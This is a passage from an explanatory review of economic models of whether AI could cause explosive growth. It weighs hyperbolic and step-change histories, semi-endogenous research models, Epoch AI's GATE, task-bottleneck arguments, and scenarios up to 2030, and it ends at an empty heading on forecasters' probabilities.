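This rules out a history of steady 2% growth, which both sides of the dispute already reject. It doesn't show which side is right, because the subsistence floor limits income per person, not total output. In Kremer's simple model, income per person never rises, and better technology only supports more people. World population grew more than two hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1800 while income per person stayed close to subsistence, which is consistent with either a smooth acceleration or a sudden jump.

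Jones also objects to treating past growth as a series of tenfold increases. If early growth was 0.3%, it has since risen tenfold, but if it was 0.03% it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero the ratio is infinite. In Jones's view, history clearly shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points, whereas going from 3% to 30% would add twenty-seven.

### A sequence of jumps

Ratios between growth rates are central to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). Hanson took De Long's preferred output series, replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates going back to two million BCE, and described the result as a few modes of growth, each with a constant rate.

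In the simplest version, the modes are separate economies whose outputs add up. A small economy that doubles every 15 years at first has little effect on total growth alongside a large one that doubles every 900. But it eventually becomes the larger of the two, and total growth then moves to its rate. Hanson prefers a version in which the old and new modes can also help or displace each other, which makes the changeover slower or faster.

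| Mode in the preferred version | Doubling time | Became the largest | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Hanson admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

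The preferred version misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But it has eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for an ordinary hyperbola, so Christiano's objection applies. It has also predicted later growth poorly. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never approached. In the model, the changeover from farming to industry is gradual and only reaches its midpoint in 2020, when growth is about 5.5%. That is still well above the actual trend of 3%, so Hanson's model overshoots recent growth, though by less than the hyperbola does. De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods is probably part of the reason.

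Hanson then asked what would happen if the next jump resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than 60-million-fold in a year. The simpler version splits the industrial era into two modes and gives a much wider range, from under three weeks to four years. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but not count as explosive growth. Hanson's possible dates for the jump run from 1963 to 2162, and four of them fall between 2066 and 2075.

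Three past jumps, one of them involving brain size, can't support estimates as precise as these. Hanson fitted both versions to data ending in 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the 37-fold growth in the series. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth. Jones's worry about ratios applies here too, although more to hunting than to farming. If 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, average population growth from then until 1500 falls only from 0.04% to 0.03% a year. The rate for hunter-gatherers could be wrong by much more.

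Growth could still jump again even if the smooth curve is wrong. Garfinkel wrote that someone fully convinced of the step-change view would see two jumps in human history and should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Roodman added that if each jump brings a much faster mode, later jumps could follow within days, which is close to what the hyperbola predicts. Neither thinks this is inevitable, and Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

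Garfinkel's 50% estimate has no deadline, and the chance of a jump this century depends heavily on whether one counts years or doublings of output. If a jump is equally likely in any year, two jumps in twelve thousand years imply about a 1% chance of another before 2100. Christiano suggests counting doublings instead. Hanson's hunting and farming modes each lasted about eight doublings, and at 3% growth the world economy will double about three more times by 2100. That implies a chance of about one in three.

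The second way of counting, by doublings, has some support. Hunting lasted about two million years and farming about seven thousand, yet output doubled a similar number of times in each. Hanson suggests this may be because people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a faster way to grow. But in his preferred version, output had already doubled more than nine times under industry by 2000 without another jump in growth.

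## Why did growth stop accelerating, and could AI restart it?

Growth in the richest countries has been steady since the late nineteenth century. Davidson argues that it accelerated before then because richer economies supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the economies richer still. It stopped accelerating when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, an economy could again turn extra output into extra workers and researchers, this time by building machines.

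Whether growth would then accelerate depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much of production relies on inputs in fixed supply.

### How ideas, output and people fed each other

An input to production is accumulable if its stock rises when output rises. Machines are the usual example, because a richer economy can build more of them. In a farming society people were accumulable too, since more food meant more surviving children. Technology also built up, because more people made more inventions, and land was the only input that stayed fixed.

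Ideas differ from the other inputs because, as in Kremer's model, everyone can use them at once. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and land while its technology stays the same, output doubles, because the new half can copy what the old half does. If technology doubles as well, so that the same workers and machines produce twice as much, output quadruples. Output then rises by a larger proportion than the inputs, which economists call increasing returns.

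When higher output increases all these inputs, part of each gain goes into more people, tools and inventions, so the next gain can be proportionally larger and growth speeds up. If an important input stops increasing with output, the extra output can only increase the others, and each gain may be smaller than the last.

### Fewer children and harder ideas

Davidson dates the break to about 1880. After that, extra output in the leading economies still bought machines and research, but it no longer led to more people because of the demographic transition. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory implies. The date fits the world as a whole less well, since the growth rates of population and output both kept rising until the 1960s.

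Falling birth rates can't be the whole explanation, because the number of researchers kept growing quickly. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, that the number has grown by about 4% a year for a century, which is a fiftyfold increase. Technology is usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital. Over the same period, TFP has grown at a steady 1.5% or 2% a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as before, it should now be growing fifty times as fast.

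Ideas have evidently become harder to find. Halperin compares research to picking fruit, where the low-hanging fruit goes first. This could be a rival explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. Perhaps the easy discoveries ran out, and growth would have levelled off even if families had stayed large. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because machines could make up for slower population growth, but new ideas would still be harder to find.

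### The condition for acceleration

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives technology but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. Write A for technology and R for research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the equation

growth rate of A = θR^λ / A^φ

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly progress slows as technology advances. The growth rate of A is constant only if R^λ and A^φ grow equally fast. That requires

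growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/φ

So r is the long-run percentage rise in technology from 1% more research. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the US economy. Halperin's round numbers give a similar value of 0.375 (1.5% divided by 4%).

The other half of the model is production:

Y = AX^(1−e)N^e

Here X stands for all the inputs that accumulate and N for those that don't. The exponent e is the output share of N, so 1% more N raises output by e%. If technology improves by r%, output rises by r% at first. Some of the extra output goes into more X, which raises output again, and so on, until output has risen by (r/e)%. If research effort rises in proportion to output, the next round starts with (r/e)% more research. The rounds get larger if r is greater than e and smaller if r is less than e.

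The same result follows from the equations. When X stays in proportion to output and N is fixed, A is proportional to Y^e. Putting this into the first equation, with R proportional to Y, gives g = aY^B, the hyperbolic equation from before, with

B = φ(r − e)

B is positive, and growth accelerates, when r is greater than e.

Workers receive roughly 60% of income in rich countries, so e is about 0.6 while people do the work, or 0.7 with land included. If machines could do all labour, e would cover only land and natural resources and would fall to perhaps 0.1.

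| Economy | e | Rise in output from 1% more research (r/e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work, and their number is fixed | 0.6 | 0.53% | Slows |
| Farming, with population following output | 0.33 | 0.96% | Almost steady |
| Machines do all the work | 0.1 | 3.2% | Accelerates |

The farming row uses a land share of one third, as in the earlier example from Kremer's model. It suggests that if r was also 0.32 in the farming era, ideas getting harder to find could nearly have stopped the acceleration even without the fall in birth rates. Nobody knows what r was then. A somewhat higher value would give the smooth acceleration that Kremer and Roodman describe, while 0.32 gives nearly exponential growth, which is closer to Garfinkel's reading of the record before 1700. The case that AI could restart the acceleration depends less on the exact value of r, because the last row passes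 the test by a wide margin.

By the same arithmetic, machines wouldn't have to do all the work. With labour at 0.6 and land at 0.1, e falls below 0.32 once machines do about 63% of it by value, as long as the remaining human tasks don't slow down the rest.

The calculation makes several simplifications. It keeps e fixed, although a scarce input may take a larger share as everything else becomes abundant. It also assumes that the economy invests fixed fractions of its output in machines and research, treats all research as a single activity, and ignores delays between a discovery and its use. The estimate of r comes from decades of human research in one country, which also used ideas from abroad. The first row is optimistic, because spending on research can rise with output but the number of human researchers can't keep up for long.

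Passing the test also isn't enough to show how quickly growth would accelerate. If λ is 1, B in the last row is about 0.69, a little above Roodman's 0.55. An economy that starts at 3% growth and follows that equation takes 44 years to reach 30%. If λ is 0.4 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and r stays the same, it takes 109 years. These figures leave out the growth that comes from building large numbers of machine workers, which could be much faster.

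### What the same model predicts without AI

The semi-endogenous model predicts that growth will eventually slow if machines don't replace people. The number of researchers has grown by 4% a year, partly because a rising share of people went into research. If population grows by 1% a year, that share has to double about every 24 years to sustain that rate, which can't go on indefinitely. Once the share stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

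With r at 0.32, growth of 4% a year in the number of researchers sustains technology growth of 1.3% a year, while growth of 1% sustains only 0.3%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still improve, but more and more slowly. With λ at 1, its growth rate would fall from 1.3% a year to about 0.4% after fifty years.

Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible this century, alongside explosive growth. Birth rates are still falling, so anyone who forecasts 2% annual growth in income per person until 2100 needs to explain why research effort will keep expanding. Many economists who make that forecast simply extend the trend of the last 150 years. On this theory, that trend depended on a growing supply of researchers, and AI might be the only way to maintain even the present growth rate.

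### Automating research

AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. If AI systems took over most of that research, software could improve quickly while people still did nearly everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-endogenous growth model with several research sectors that help each other. It calls any super-exponential growth "explosive", a much lower bar than 30% a year.

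Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. In the interview, Halperin puts the strength of diminishing returns at 3 for the whole economy, 1 for software and 0.2 for computer hardware. These are values of φ with λ set to 1, so r is about 0.33, 1 and 5 respectively. Chips have improved by about 40% a year for decades, which by these figures required research to grow by only about 8% a year.

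The software figure is important because of what happens when AI does the research. Suppose programmers find a way to run an AI system with half the computing. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore proportional to software efficiency, S, and with a fixed stock of chips

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ / S^φ

If r is above 1, λ is larger than φ, and software progress accelerates even without new hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows over time. Halperin's figure implies an r of exactly 1, at which the two effects cancel and software improves at a constant rate. Other estimates are above 1, including one of 1.25 based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

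Software progress is so close to the borderline that a small boost from elsewhere can make it accelerate. In the model, that boost comes from two feedback loops. First, better AI can design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Halperin gives the example of AlphaChip, an AI system that Google has used to design its own AI chips. Second, higher output pays for more research of every kind. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes super-exponential when these two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

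In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. This result holds even if AI cannot yet do some essential tasks, as long as automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

The six years begin when software research is already fully automated, so the result doesn't give a date for the event. It also depends on r, which is hard to measure. Researchers infer r from how fast a technology improved while its research workforce grew, but other things changed at the same time. Halperin says an experiment would be ideal. For software, a fairly small error matters, because an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.25 are on opposite sides of the line. For the economy as a whole, r could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the answer, if e really is 0.1.

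Halperin thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion often overlook diminishing returns. An AI that improves itself won't necessarily cause one, because each improvement may make the next harder to find by more than it increases the AI's ability to find it. But he notes that hardware research has the weakest diminishing returns of any sector for which there is an estimate, so diminishing returns should weaken across the whole economy as computing becomes a larger part of it.

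### Building workers

Output could also grow quickly without any technological progress, if AI systems can do human jobs and are cheap to build. A country can't double its human workforce in a year, but it might double its number of computers. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve, once machines do most jobs.

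Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap a digital worker would have to be. They assumed that labour accounts for 70% of output and capital for 30%, and that the economy invests a fraction s of its output in both. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one digital worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

One estimate is that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware with that capacity cost around $15,000 at the time. At that price, an economy needs to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries.

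The formula ignores wear and tear, which it assumes is far below 30% a year. But *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, assumes that 30% of computing hardware fails and 6.5% of other capital wears out each year. At these rates, the economy that was growing at 30% a year would grow at only about 9%. Getting back to 30% would require investing about 34% of output or lowering the cost of a digital worker to about $7,000. Cheaper chips could make up that difference fairly quickly, but it is much less certain whether software could match the brain's efficiency.

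GATE combines this kind of growth with a model of how AI improves. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. With more computing power, developers can train AI systems to do a larger share of tasks and run more copies of them. These systems raise output, and part of the increase funds more computing power.

In the paper's model, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once a system has been trained with about 10^36.5 calculations, counting better software as extra computing. That is about 60 billion times as much as the largest training run at the start of 2025. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's report, which partly used comparisons with the brain and evolution, and the paper's own range is 10^33 to 10^41. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in computing automates about another 15% of tasks.

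Tasks that AI can't do still hold back output in GATE. Suppose digital workers supply unlimited labour for a fraction f of tasks, while human workers stay in their old jobs and other capital stays the same. With the default settings, output is 1/(1 − f) times as large as with no automation. Automating half of all tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the gain comes when most tasks are already automated. Going from 10% of tasks automated to 90% over a decade would raise output by about 25% a year, even with no increase in other capital.

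Epoch AI's announcement of its model, *GATE* (2025), reports growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. In the model, the acceleration takes about a decade. Computing investment can exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when the model came out, and most of this spending comes before AI produces much.

GATE produces that early spending because a single planner, who knows in advance what AI will be able to do, chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Real investors have to guess, and they compete with each other. GATE has optional settings for uncertainty and for investors who capture only part of the benefit of research, but Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* mentions that more than a fifth of output can go into AI even when the planner is unsure how much AI can automate.

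The default scenario is already far from reality. It puts a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI immediately, whereas Halperin estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending in the year before the interview was about 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion. The scenario also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, but growth in 2026 is still close to its usual 3%.

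Epoch AI calls the immediate investment unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when many jobs would need robots. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and warns that some may come from errors in the optimisation. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, considers several of its cost assumptions controversial but values having explicit equations to argue about.

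GATE also leaves out general research by AI, which would make growth faster. In the model, AI improves chips and software, but all other technology stays the same. Including general research would make growth hyperbolic for many settings, and the planner's calculation breaks down when future consumption is infinite. Growth in models like GATE comes only from building more machines and digital workers, so it tends to level off after full automation. GATE can therefore show how a surge might begin, but not whether growth would keep accelerating.

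### Using the models where nobody has tested them

All these results come from applying equations for an economy run by people to one run by machines. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that economists have not tested the models under such conditions. In the data behind the estimate of r, people did the research and technology never grew by more than a few per cent a year. No country's e has ever fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

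Erdil and Besiroglu list three facts in the models' favour that semi-endogenous theory explains. Growth accelerated when population depended on technology, it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and its highest long-run rate was close to the highest rate of population growth, at around 3%. This support is weaker than it may seem, because economists knew the broad facts before they built the theory and the smooth acceleration before 1800 is in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite studies in which the theory fits recent data on research and productivity better than its rivals do. These studies are more useful evidence, but they are still about slow growth.

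Other theories also fit the recent record. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* attributes most of the fall in progress per researcher to ideas getting harder to find, but it compares the semi-endogenous approach with a rival school. In the rival models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products and researchers spread out across them, so each product improves no faster than before. A huge increase in AI researchers might then bring more variety but little lasting acceleration. In both schools' models, a shortage of labour limits output at any given time, so digital workers would still raise output a great deal. Some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of researchers. If they are right, more AI workers alone may not be enough to restart the acceleration.

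The argument for explosive growth draws on models of recent growth as well as theories of ancient history. Davidson took models that economists had designed to explain recent steady growth and changed one assumption, so that machines can substitute very well for people. Most of the models then predict explosive growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI can do essentially all work. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the outcomes in an earlier version of the paper range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time.

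This agreement is some evidence that the models are right, but they aren't independent. Most assume that machines can replace people almost perfectly, and their results depend mainly on that assumption, so they may all be wrong in the same way. Their authors also overlap. Davidson wrote the 2021 report and co-wrote the 2026 paper on automated research, and Erdil and Besiroglu led the work on GATE.

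A forecast of steady growth has a similar weakness. It extends a trend from a period when machines could do only some of people's work to one when they might do nearly all of it. If that change happens, any forecast has to go beyond past experience. The semi-endogenous model at least shows what would have to be true for growth not to accelerate. If e is 0.1, r would have to be below 0.1, which is less than a third of Bloom's estimate. A large enough e would also prevent acceleration. GATE allows land and natural resources a share of up to 0.3, and at that value Bloom's estimate of r exceeds e by only 0.02.

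## What could keep growth low even with very capable AI?

Growth could stay low if scarce inputs take a growing share of output, a possibility that the condition for acceleration left out. If AI makes some work almost free, people may spend most of their money on the work it can't do, and growth then depends on how fast productivity rises in that work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to this argument. Growth could also stay low because firms adopt AI slowly, data centres and factories take time to build, or governments restrict the technology.

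### Free tasks and bottleneck tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over production one task at a time. Some tasks are bottlenecks because they are essential but hard to automate or speed up. How much they limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When some tasks have unlimited output, total output is also unlimited if σ is 1 or more, but stays finite if σ is below 1 because every task is essential.

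Suppose that half of all spending goes on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that it can't. Write a and b for the amounts of each that the economy gets done. Total output is then

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = ½a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½b^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is 0.5, the exponents are all −1, and this becomes

1/Y = 1/(2a) + 1/(2b)

Start with a and b at 1, so that output is also 1. Then let AI increase a while b stays the same.

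| Amount of AI tasks (a) | Total output (Y) | Share of spending on AI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Output can't more than double, however much AI does. The price of AI tasks falls faster than their quantity rises, so their share of total spending shrinks, while the share spent on tasks that nobody can speed up grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

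Growth could still be very fast for a while. If *a* rises by 40% a year, output grows by 17% in the first year but by only 3.5% in the seventh.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. (This is Charles Jones; Benjamin Jones is the economist who reviewed Davidson's report.) If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

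(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at one half, output rises by 35% if σ is 0.3, doubles if σ is 0.5, and rises eightfold if σ is 0.75. The gains are much smaller when s is smaller. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% with σ at 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% with σ at 0.5 and by about 19% with σ at 0.3.

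The answer therefore depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The model predicts this pattern when σ is below 1. This is good evidence about machines that need people to operate them, but weaker evidence about machines that could also do the operators' jobs.

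The formula also leaves out the possibility of reorganising work around the bottleneck. Suppose people did all the work in the example, and those who lost their tasks to AI moved to the other half of the tasks. Then b would double, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. Output would still be finite, but quadrupling over 15 years means growth of almost 10% a year.

### How long bottlenecks could delay an explosion

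Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, and they used US data to estimate how much past growth came from removing them. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later TFP growth. Better machines did little for growth unless they also spread to new tasks.

This estimate depends on which tasks firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for that information, and they describe the measurement as heroic. In their main results, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

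They then simulated a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises very slowly, reaching only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

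In the slow simulation's central case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth rises towards 19% a year, though it takes far longer than a century to get close. For the next 75 years, this path looks the same as one on which people keep 3% of tasks permanently. Observers could therefore see decades of ordinary growth without learning whether explosive growth was coming.

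The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are probably too early for an economy that automates at that pace. But AI could also automate tasks faster than the computer industry ever did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 for this reason. It also puts 2040 growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13%, while the March 2026 draft gives 9.6% and warns that its numbers may change. The simulations support the claim that bottlenecks can delay an explosion by decades more strongly than they support any particular date.

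### What 15% growth in 2030 would take

Charles Jones also co-authored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy up to 2030 and which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. The model divides jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers.

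The gain in productivity comes from multiplying a few numbers together. For the middle scenario in 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks, that people actually use it for 40% of that work, and that each use cuts costs by 0.45 in logarithms, which is equivalent to 57% more output for the same cost. Labour receives 60% of income, so TFP rises by roughly

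0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because AI also makes it profitable to build more capital, such as computers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
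| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs for these three scenarios to cover the range of published views, and they don't assign a probability to any scenario. The last column shows growth reaching about 15% if AI spreads and improves as much as that scenario assumes, and it isn't a forecast by Anthropic.

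The conditions for the extreme scenario are demanding. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, so it was involved in about 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years, while the modest scenario requires less than a threefold increase. In the extreme scenario, AI must also more than double productivity wherever people use it, usually by replacing the worker, and it must create no new tasks for people.

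Building enough capital may be the hardest condition to meet. The extreme scenario requires 56% more capital in 2030 than the economy would have without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two. Adding it in three and a half years would take about half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. Even in GATE's unrealistic default scenario, only a fifth of world output goes into AI.

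Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They justify this by noting that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance from around the world and build in a year or two. If investment responds less strongly to higher returns, GDP in 2030 is 21% higher than it would be without AI, rather than 32%. With no extra capital, growth in 2030 would be roughly 8%, with 7.3% from TFP and the rest from the usual contribution of capital and workers.

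The model is conservative in other ways. It leaves out advances in robotics, and AI has almost no effect on research by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson and Halperin in which automated research can lead to a singularity.

The three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with all of them. They also end in 2030, so they don't show whether 15% growth would last. As the example with free tasks showed, a burst of automation can produce very fast growth that lasts only a few years.

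### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", although they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory once machines replace labour, but argue that five assumptions must all hold for it to happen in practice. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and 4% or 5% a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, though they have bet money that growth will stay below 15%.

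Automation may not spread quickly across the whole economy, because new technology usually spreads slowly. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. AI needs fewer new wires and motors than electricity did, and Korinek and colleagues say adoption in all three of their scenarios is slower than the recent uptake of leading language models. Still, only 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and most of those used it for few tasks.

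Part of the delay may come from tasks that are linked, so that doing one helps with another. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell gave the example of someone who has to explain an idea in an email and then discuss it on a call. AI might write the email faster. But if the person still has to make the call, it may be quicker overall to write the email themselves, because that is how they learn the material. In that case AI saves no time until it can do both tasks, and then it saves a lot. Trammell concludes that the gains from automation could come later and more suddenly than task models predict.

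Regulation could also slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it might prevent explosive growth, but argue that this would generally take lasting global coordination, because countries have strong incentives to use AI and it keeps getting cheaper to train. One permissive country might be enough to start explosive growth. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%. World growth would be just under 10% in the first year and would pass 20% after about seven years. But that country would need enough chips, energy and materials, and other countries could restrict its supplies.

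**Spending could shift away from what AI automates.** This is Baumol's cost disease. Moll and Imas suggest that spending could go instead to messy jobs, services that people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, DC, who earn about $17 an hour although machines can already pour coffee. As people get richer, they can afford to pay more for human service.

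Human work doesn't always limit growth, though. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for output to keep rising, from supplementary work, which isn't essential for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu add that people who expect a preference for human-made goods to limit growth may underestimate AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that few critics specify how much growth their objections would allow. This is a strong reply to arguments about physical limits. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the resources we use now couldn't support an economy 30 times larger. Even if the economy could never pass that size, it could grow by 30% a year for 13 years before reaching it. Limits on how fast people can build are more relevant than limits on the economy's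 final size. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years between investing and getting results lower growth only slightly. But that result applies once the boom is under way, and the extreme scenario shows how much construction a boom by 2030 would need.

**Growth could stay low if demand or investment is weak.** The writer Martin Ford argued that workers who lose their jobs to machines are also the customers for what the machines make. Imas discusses this argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so they could buy about as much. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Growth then depends on those owners spending or investing the extra income.

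Their model can't settle this, because it leaves out the effect of job losses on demand. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, which could cause a recession if those workers cut their spending before anyone else increases theirs. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that governments and central banks can make up for a temporary shortfall in demand. That seems right in principle, but they would have to act unusually fast.

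**AI-driven cyber incidents could destroy economic value.** Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if production is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link, such as an attack on the financial system, can be very costly. But a single attack would lower output once, without necessarily lowering growth afterwards. To bring 15% growth down to 9%, new attacks would have to destroy about 5% of output every year.

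**Automating research with AI may not cause explosive progress in technology.** Diminishing returns could prevent it, as the previous section explained, and Trammell adds that research is hard to speed up by adding researchers. A factory can hire more engineers to improve an assembly line, but no number of them can achieve more than a limited amount in five minutes. Standard models leave out this limit, so they could overestimate how much AI would speed up research. But Trammell thinks they could also underestimate it, because large research teams are inefficient partly because people communicate slowly, and AI systems might not have that problem.

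Double-digit growth may not require all five assumptions. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with AI involved in less than a third of all work and almost no contribution from automated research. A year or two of double-digit growth therefore requires less than Moll and Imas suggest, although a decade of it might require all five. The assumptions also aren't independent. Rapid progress in research, for instance, would make it easier to automate messy jobs and find substitutes for scarce materials, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance of double-digit growth.

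Moll and Imas recommend choosing a growth rate by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. This is a useful check on careless talk of 15% or 30% growth. But people's sense of what sounds like a lot comes from living with growth of 2% or 3%, so it is weak evidence that growth will stay near that rate.

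### Gains that real GDP may miss

AI could also improve people's lives much faster than it raises measured GDP. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending, so a free product has no weight, however useful it is. If someone asks a free chatbot for advice instead of paying an adviser $100, measured output falls, even though the person may be just as well informed. GDP also largely excludes work people do for themselves at home, and Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI's help with it.

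New products cause a deeper problem, because they have no earlier price for comparison. Trammell imagines an economy in which people consume only horses. Twice as many horses count as twice as much consumption, so real GDP can rise without limit. But no number of horses would give people what a middle-class American has today, so we can't properly use a single number to compare an economy that makes more of the same things with one that invents new ones.

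GDP could therefore understate or overstate how much AI benefits people. AI could bring disease cures that hardly show up in GDP, or it could multiply the output of familiar goods that people barely want more of. Forecasts of explosive growth are still about the official figure. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the output that statistical agencies measure, provided that the agencies use methods at least as good as today's.

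Unless mismeasurement becomes far worse than in the past, it is unlikely to hide growth of 30% a year. De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth when spread over two centuries.

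## What probabilities have forecasters given?

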